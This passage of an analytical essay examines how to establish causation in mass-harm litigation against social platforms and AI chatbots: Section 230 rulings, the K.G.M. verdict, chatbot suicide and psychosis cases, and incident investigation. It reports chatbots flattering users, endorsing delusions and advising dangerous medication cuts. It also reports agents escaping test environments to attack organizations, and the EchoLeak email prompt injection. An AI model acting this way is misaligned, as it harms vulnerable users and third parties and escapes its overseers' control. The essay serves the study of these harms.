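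This argument may have been the plaintiffs' best chance of getting past Section 230, but it would have led to a trial about moderation. Experts would have argued over how many posts users would have reported, how quickly Facebook would have removed them, and whether removing them would have prevented any attacks. The plaintiffs could have won without anyone examining how the feed ranked posts.

### Two shootings and a killing in Ethiopia

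When one person carries out an attack, investigators can at least look for that person's account. In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, killed nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, including the pastor, Clementa Pinckney. One of Pinckney's daughters sued Meta, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had helped radicalize Roof. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her suit, relying mainly on Section 230.

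A jury would have had an obvious rival explanation to consider, because Roof, in his manifesto, traced his conversion to a Google search about crime that led him to a white supremacist organization's website. He may have been wrong about what changed him, or left something out. Facebook's records of what it had recommended to him, and when, would have been a good test of both explanations.

In May 2022 an 18-year-old gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit, Discord and other companies, arguing that addictive products had kept him online and steered him toward racist material. A trial judge let the suits continue, but in July 2025 a state appeals court dismissed them by three votes to two.

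The majority addressed causation without hearing evidence. They reasoned that addictive features alone, whatever the content, could not reasonably be said to have caused a mass murder, especially since the gunman's own crime came in between. They also reasoned that if the racist content was what mattered, Section 230 protected the companies. This reasoning does not account for the possibility that both were necessary. A supply of racist posts and a design that keeps a teenager online for hours might together radicalize him when neither would alone, in which case each would be a but-for cause.

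The facts might still have favored most of the defendants. The gunman mainly credited 4chan, an anonymous forum that moves a discussion to the top when someone replies to it. Unlike the recommendation systems that the plaintiffs blamed, 4chan does not tailor the order to each user.

A case in Kenya could avoid Section 230. In the autumn of 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook posts attacked Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor from the Tigrayan minority, and included details that could help people find him. Gunmen shot him outside his home on November 3. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had reported the posts and that Facebook agreed to remove one only after the killing. In December 2022 he and others asked Kenya's High Court to order changes to Facebook's algorithm and a fund for victims. Moderators in Nairobi had handled posts from Ethiopia, and in April 2025 the court ruled that it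 could hear the case. According to the Guardian, the court had not yet heard it in August 2026.

The professor's death resembles the best-supported killings in the Rwandan case, because the posts singled out one man and the attack came within weeks. The judges could reasonably find that the posts contributed to it. To blame ranking, they would also need to know whether and how the posts reached the killers, because people who followed the page would have seen them in a newest-first feed too.

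### What jurors decided about K.G.M.

Lawsuits by young people have reached trial because their lawyers blame features that keep users on an app, rather than anything other users posted. According to the digital rights group EFF, the judge overseeing thousands of federal cases ruled that Section 230 protects some of these features but not others. Meta and TikTok appealed. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals as premature, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026), so it has not decided whether Section 230's immunity covers such claims.

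K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, brought the first of these cases to reach a jury in California's state courts. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. According to PBS, TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

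Much of the expert evidence concerned general causation, meaning whether such features can harm young people at all. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for K.G.M., compared social media to an addictive drug. Before the trial, the judge had found the methods of most of the plaintiffs' experts sound enough to let them testify, without deciding whether their conclusions were right.

The companies focused on specific causation. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers cited records showing that she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. That is a strong objection to blaming short videos, but it provides little evidence about her use of the rest of YouTube when she was younger.

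Jurors used the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) to decide whether Meta had been negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram" and whether this negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." They answered a separate question about whether Meta knew, or should have known, that the product was likely to be dangerous for minors. The YouTube form had the same questions.

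California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The instructions also include a but-for test, which judges can leave out when several causes were each sufficient to produce the harm.

A plaintiff can meet this test without proving that Instagram doubles the risk of mental illness. Even if the probability that the app caused an average patient's illness is below the more-likely-than-not threshold, jurors can reasonably find a higher probability for a particular patient after hearing when her symptoms began, how she used the app and what her therapists observed.

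On March 25, 2026, the jury found both companies negligent and answered yes to both causal questions. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question, according to Good Morning America, and they assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the total award at $6 million.

The percentages divide the blame, so they do not mean that Instagram caused 70 percent of her illness. The jurors found that the design of two apps hurt one person, but they did not say which feature harmed her. They may have blamed Instagram's ranking, its notifications, or simply the fact that Meta let a nine-year-old use it, so the verdict does not establish how much ranking contributed, if at all.

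### Why the verdict does not carry over to ethnic violence

*Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims* (Waughn, 2026) presents K.G.M.'s case as a model for other plaintiffs. K.G.M. was both the user and the victim, so the causal chain ran from the app to her behavior and then to her health. The Rohingya could not easily follow that model, because their causal chain runs through a propagandist who wrote a post, a reader who believed it and an attacker who chose to burn a village.

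A longer chain is harder to prove even when the evidence for each step is equally good. Suppose that jurors are 80 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it. For a user's own illness there might be two steps, from design to heavy use and from heavy use to harm:

0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent

For an attack on a village there might be four, from ranking to exposure, to belief, to a decision to attack, and to harm that would not otherwise have occurred:

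0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41 percent

The first claim is more likely true than not, and the second is probably false. Jurors seldom multiply probabilities, and a long story may persuade them because each part sounds plausible.

The attackers' crimes also raise the question of proximate cause. In many American states, plaintiffs can still win if the defendant should have foreseen such a crime. The activists' warnings to Facebook would have given the Rohingya strong evidence of foreseeability, but they would still have to prove that a different feed would have spared their villages.

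The instruction to ignore content would be an even greater obstacle in a case about incitement against the Rohingya. Lawyers could tell K.G.M.'s story without describing a single post, because an endless feed can keep a child awake whether it shows makeup tutorials or football. But a feed can turn people against the Rohingya only by showing them posts about the Rohingya, so an incitement case would make no sense if lawyers could not discuss those posts.

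### What a verdict or settlement is worth as evidence

A verdict is stronger evidence than a news report or a leaked slide because both sides could challenge the facts presented. But jurors give no reasons, and the few early cases tried out of thousands may not be typical. If, for example, juries found for the plaintiff in 70 percent of cases in which an app contributed to the harm and in 35 percent of cases in which it did not, a verdict for the plaintiff would double the odds that the app contributed. Someone who had thought this 50 percent likely should then consider it 67 percent likely. That would be a meaningful change in the estimate for K.G.M., but the verdict would change estimates for young users in general much less.

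Settlements are even weaker evidence of causation. In August 2026, a group of states brought Meta to trial before a federal jury in Oakland. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Accounts of the settlement's scope differ. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) reports a deal with 47 states, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports a $17.1 billion agreement with 29 states, which the judge has approved.

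A company can have good reason to pay such a sum even if it expects to win, so the payment need not be an admission. If Meta had thought there was a 5 percent chance of losing $400 billion, its expected loss would have been $20 billion, and settling for $17 billion would have been cheaper. Settling would also have spared its chief executive a public cross-examination. The payment shows that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but that risk depended on jurors and penalties as well as on its products.

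The states also accused Meta of hiding the dangers of its apps. A company can mislead the public about even a small risk, so a verdict for the states might have established that Meta deceived the public without settling how many young people its apps had harmed.

The evidence from these cases may be more useful than their outcomes, because researchers can check an internal experiment presented to a jury but can do little with the jury's finding of causation. The settlement might also produce new evidence. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook. If Meta introduces them in some states before others, researchers could compare young people's health in the two groups of states, which would be a better test of whether the platforms' design causes harm than either trial.

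## Investigating mass harm from AI chatbots and agents

A chatbot writes text for its user, while an agent is an AI system that can take actions itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In the ranking cases, investigators struggled to find out what the software had shown to whom. With chatbots and agents, they can read the conversation or the log of actions, and if the company has kept the model, they can run it again on the same input. This helps greatly in explaining a single death or break-in, but much less with harm spread thinly over hundreds of millions of users, because investigators still need to know how many of those people would have come to harm anyway.

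### What a transcript can settle

The best-known cases are the suicides of two American teenagers, which *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites as examples of cases widely covered in the news. Sewell Setzer III, 14, used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and his mother filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2024. Adam Raine, 16, used ChatGPT, and his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in 2025. Section 230 is a weaker defense in these cases because the companies' own software wrote the messages.

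In the Garcia case, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence on causation. Raine's parents alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

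All of these statements about Raine could be true. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, when it did so and how the user replied. It can rule out some explanations, since a reply that came after the user acted cannot have contributed to the act. But it cannot show what Raine would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation, or if he had never started one. His history makes it more likely both that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT and that a bad reply would do serious damage.

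A causal link is easier to test when the chatbot gives an instruction and the user follows it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Investigators could compare the schedule with the pills she had left, and a neurologist could judge whether cutting the dose at that rate was likely to be fatal. The main remaining question would be whether she would have stopped the drug without the chatbot's schedule, perhaps more abruptly.

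Delusions are harder to attribute to a chatbot, because the illness usually has other possible causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, used excerpts from a patient's conversations to show that a chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He had also taken drugs that can cause mania. The psychiatrists treated the chatbot as one of several factors and not the primary cause. A single case of this kind can't support a much stronger conclusion.

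The number of suits is growing quickly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and they also count five new private complaints. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are hardly eight independent pieces of evidence.

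### Running the model again

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so rerunning a conversation once proves little. Suppose a chatbot told a user to stop taking a medicine. Investigators restore the version that wrote this, give it the same conversation 1,000 times, and get similar advice 30 times. The previous version gives such advice 6 times in 1,000. The update therefore made the advice five times as likely, and the formula for the probability of causation gives (5 − 1)/5, or an 80 percent chance that this user would not have received it from the old version. Investigators would still have to establish whether the advice changed what the user did.

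The method works best for short conversations. Over weeks, the user's messages depend on the chatbot's earlier replies, so a different version would have led to a different conversation. If investigators give that version the old transcript up to message 400, they test how it responds to a conversation it might never have had. They can instead start from the first message and simulate the user, but then the result depends on how well they simulate a person who is becoming ill.

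*DelusionEval* (2026) builds a test for chatbots from the transcripts of 18 users who reported "delusional spirals". Current models still behaved in ways characteristic of such spirals, which is good evidence that the problem did not disappear with one retired model. However, the results concern what chatbots write under test, and the 18 people who came forward may not resemble other users.

Investigators need more than the saved model to reproduce a chatbot's or agent's output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists other factors that can change the output, including the system prompt (standing instructions the company adds to every conversation), the random seed and the surrounding software. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.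 Rerunning the model without that prompt would probably not have reproduced the problem.

They also recommend that companies keep a log of every change. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own might have caused this in combination. An investigator would need to test the changes one at a time and together to check that.

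### What OpenAI's estimates leave out

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so these shares amount to roughly 1.3 million and 600,000 people.

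The numbers are shocking, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT harmed anyone. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent means that 1,500 out of a million users show signs of planning suicide. Without ChatGPT, the number among the same people might have been 1,300, in which case ChatGPT added 200, or 1,700, in which case it prevented 200. It might also have been 1,500, in which case ChatGPT had no net effect. OpenAI would have published the same figure in all three cases. Even a higher rate among users than among other people would not establish harm, because people already at risk may be more likely to use ChatGPT, just as sick people are more likely to go to hospitals.

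One also cannot directly compare the figure with surveys of the general population, because those usually ask about the past year, while OpenAI counted a week. ChatGPT's users differ from the population in age and many other ways, and people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from an interviewer.

The share is also an uncertain count. OpenAI warns that its system must accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and that the system detects 800 of them but wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else. It would then flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent of users, and about 700 of them, nearly half, would be false alarms.

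OpenAI's comparison of two models is more useful for studying causes. Clinicians rated replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result is decent evidence that the choice of model affects what vulnerable people read. To find out whether it also affects how many of them die, someone would have to compare deaths among users of the two models.

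### Patients, surveys and experiments

The most careful search of medical records so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, in which Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) examined notes on 215,712 patients at an American medical center. They found 28 people whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 cases and to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

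Of the 28 interactions, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's known sycophancy, but say their design cannot establish causation. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The notes cover about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so the monthly rate rose about 4.5-fold. But the number of weekly ChatGPT users rose about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, and by then doctors had heard of "AI psychosis" and had a reason to ask about it. The sycophantic update of April 2025 came almost a year after the release, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

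A release date can also mislead when a chatbot's audience changes at about the same time as the chatbot. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to increase in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out. OpenAI also opened the new model to free users, so the increase may not be due to the model alone.

Bergson and colleagues also write that their prevalence of 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. The similarity means little, because the first figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the second is a share of ChatGPT users in a week. Doctors may have missed many cases, so 28 is better treated as a minimum than as the total.

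Other researchers collected reports directly from the public. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 of these reports, of which 55 percent described delusions, 57 percent social isolation and 17 percent job loss. About a third of the people had a previous mental illness. Because only people who believed a chatbot had done harm had reason to respond, these percentages describe what such harm looks like but cannot show how common it is.

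Surveys of broader groups have a different weakness. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily AI users had 30 percent greater odds of at least moderate depression. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the probability that it caused a given daily user's depression would be at most about 23 percent by the usual formula. Depression may also lead people to use chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed young people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

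Access to people's conversations with a chatbot is not enough to establish whether it harmed them. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that people with more symptoms of depression used ChatGPT more late at night and confided in it more. The researchers could not tell why these people used it at night, and noted that insomnia, loneliness or shift work could explain it.

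Random assignment can show whether chatbots cause harm, at least for mild outcomes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Given a choice of styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. A company that trains its models on users' approval could therefore unintentionally make them more harmful, much as Facebook did by rewarding reshares.

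*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation topics. People who used their chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so that result could be confounded despite the random assignment. Everyone had a chatbot, so the experiment also could not compare people with and without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes that comparison by assigning some people to the companion app Replika and others to games for three weeks. It found no significant overall effect on their social lives.

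None of these experiments was designed to detect psychosis or suicide, because the groups would have to be enormous. Experiments on news feeds do not measure violence for the same reason. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the literature, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That seems too cautious about individual cases, since transcripts show chatbots endorsing the delusions of people who were getting worse. But it is right about the population, since nobody yet knows whether chatbots have increased the number of people who become psychotic.

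### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December, or in January if they are delayed. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information.

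Investigators can establish what happened fairly easily in such cases. A complete log shows each command the agent ran, and the victim's own records can confirm it. Investigators don't need a statistical comparison to show that the agent carried out a break-in, as they would to show that a feed caused a riot.

Responsibility is much harder to allocate. The break-in might have required all of the following: the model's skill, a flaw in the test environment, the testers' instructions, a lack of monitoring and a weakness in the victim's software. Each would be a but-for cause, and different people would have been in charge of each. If the testers had asked the agent to attack a simulated company and it mistook a real one for part of the exercise, most people would blame the testers more than if it had looked for targets on its own.

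To separate these possibilities, Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups: the system (such as its training), the context (such as a malicious web page) and errors in carrying out the task (such as misreading a request). They ask companies to keep the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of its versions, and information about the tools it used. The written reasoning that many models produce before acting is especially helpful because it may contain a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But it does not always match how the model reached its decision, so investigators should check it against what the agent did.

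Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, to show how much a public account can omit. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Outsiders know that the attack worked, but not whether the software failed to detect that the instructions were malicious or detected this and followed them anyway, which would need a different fix.

European investigators have also had trouble getting enough information. According to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office sent its requests after it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The EU's AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents took place during tests. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research, but Constantin (2026) reports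 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. A company could therefore admit that it caused the damage without having broken any rule the Commission can enforce.

### What companies must report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Indirect harm includes harm that results when a person makes a decision based on the system's output. In draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission gave the example of a doctor who relies on a system's mistaken reading of a scan.

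In the EU, a company with a high-risk system, such as some medical software, must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The EU scheduled this duty for August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems, many of them until December 2027. General chatbots mostly come under a separate duty, in force since August 2025. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The AI Office has been able to enforce this second duty since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

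"Reasonable likelihood" is a sensible threshold for a report, since people could die while a company waits for proof. Its weakness is that the company judges whether the evidence meets the threshold, and a company that never compares versions of its system is unlikely to find a link.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 500 separate suicides, they would probably not count. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents.

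Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect cases mostly from news articles. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases lack the logs and system details needed to identify a cause. Their counts are also unreliable because journalists report some harms more often than others. For example, if chatbots contributed to the deaths of 50 teenagers and 1,000 adults, journalists might report a fifth of the teenagers' deaths and a hundredth of the adults'. A database would then contain 10 of each, and readers would think the two groups were equally affected.

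Something like this may be happening, since most of the high-profile suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* also advises caution because journalists and relatives, not clinicians, often judged that a user had become dependent. A database is still a good place to notice a new kind of harm. A few reports of chatbots endorsing delusions were enough to give psychiatrists something to look for.

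Some researchers want an independent body to investigate serious cases, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American air accidents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2017. The transportation board can demand evidence, invites the manufacturer to help with the technical work, and determines a probable cause without deciding who should pay. Air accidents are easier to investigate because they are obvious, whereas if a chatbot made a rare illness slightly more common, no single event or place would draw investigators' attention.

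### A worked investigation

Suppose a company updates a popular chatbot, and over the following weeks hospitals in one country notice more emergency admissions for psychosis and mania. An independent board has the power to investigate. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The board would first order the company to preserve everything that could disappear, including both versions of the model, their system prompts, the record of who received the update and when, and the conversations. The later steps are impossible without these records, although preserving them doesn't establish the cause. The board would need to act quickly because conversations may be deleted before anyone suspects harm. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in May 2025, and a family may take longer than that to connect an illness with a chatbot.

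Next, the board's staff would check whether something else might explain the increase, such as a change in how hospitals record diagnoses or a new drug reaching the country. Then they would run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 test conversations with users who seem delusional. If the old version endorsed the delusion in 4 percent of conversations and the new one did in 12 percent, the update changed what vulnerable people were likely to read. That would justify withdrawing the update as a precaution, but it would not show that anyone had become ill.

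Companies often release updates in stages, which gives investigators a natural experiment. In this case, half of the country's regions received the update on March 1 and the other half on April 1.

| Emergency admissions | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions updated on March 1 | 5,000 | 5,600 | 5,650 |
| Regions updated on April 1 | 4,800 | 4,900 | 5,450 |

In March, when the first group of regions received the update, admissions rose by 600 there and by 100 in the second group, a difference of 500. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 140. In April the second group received the update and had 500 more admissions than the trend in the first group would predict. To explain both increases, an unrelated cause would have had to affect each half of the country in the same month as its update. That is hard to believe unless the company chose the order of the regions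 for a reason connected with mental health, a doubt that choosing the order at random would remove.

If 500 of the 5,600 admissions in March were due to the update, the probability that it caused a randomly chosen one is about 9 percent. But most of those patients may never have used the chatbot. Suppose 1,400 had used the new version. If the update affected only its users and prevented no admissions, the probability for each of the 1,400 is 500/1,400, or about 36 percent, which is still below the more-likely-than-not threshold.

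A holdout would provide a stronger test. Suppose 10 million people in the first group of regions had the new version in March, while another million, chosen at random, stayed on the old one. Hospitals would admit about 140 of every million people with the new version and about 90 of the million in the holdout, a gap about four times as large as chance would usually produce. Alarming news stories could not explain the gap, because patients and doctors in both groups would have read them. With a holdout of only 100,000, the board would compare 9 admissions with an expected 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

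Random assignment also works better for chatbots than for a news feed. The person who becomes ill is usually the person who used the chatbot, so the version one user gets has less effect on everyone else. But the holdout compares the new version with the old one, so it misses any harm they have in common.

Finally, psychiatrists would review cases with the patients' consent. They would establish when the symptoms began, whether the chatbot had introduced a belief or endorsed one the patient already held, and whether drugs or lack of sleep better explained the symptoms. The reviewers should not know which version each patient had used, and they should read just as many transcripts from patients in the holdout. Without the holdout transcripts, they would find chatbots endorsing delusions but could not tell how much the update had added. A March update cannot have caused an illness that began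 in February, but a patient whose delusion began as the chatbot's suggestion has a much stronger claim than the average of 36 percent.

Withdrawing the update would provide another test. If admissions fell again soon afterward, especially in the same order as the withdrawal, the case that the update caused the rise would be stronger. If they stayed high, the update might still have caused it, because psychosis can outlast whatever set it off.

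### Cost, privacy and candor

Storing old models and a great many conversations would be expensive, and staggering releases would slow companies down. A holdout can also harm the people kept on the older model. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced inadequate responses about suicide by 65 percent, so keeping a million people on the previous version would have exposed them to worse replies for longer. Holdouts make more sense for updates meant to make a chatbot more pleasant or capable than for urgent safety repairs. For models that people download and run on their own computers, there may be no central log and no way to organize a holdout.

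Privacy is the more serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If they knew investigators might read their conversations, some who need help might stop asking for it. Much of the example investigation could be done without reading conversations. A separate agency could match accounts with hospital records and give the board only the number of admissions in each group, and reviewers would open transcripts only with permission from the patient or the family. Long retention is harder to defend. Ezell and colleagues suggest a short default period, with longer storage for riskier uses and for cases under investigation. This would lose some evidence about harms that develop slowly.

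Liability can discourage companies from investigating whether their systems caused harm. If an engineer writes that an update probably caused 500 admissions, plaintiffs can use that statement as strong evidence against the company. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can also discourage companies from documenting incidents. American aviation law addresses this problem by barring the safety board's conclusions about probable cause from suits for damages, while letting both sides use the underlying facts. The same rule for AI would probably make companies more candid, but it would prevent victims from using the best analysis of what happened to them in court. They would need the logs, and experts able to read them, to reconstruct that analysis.
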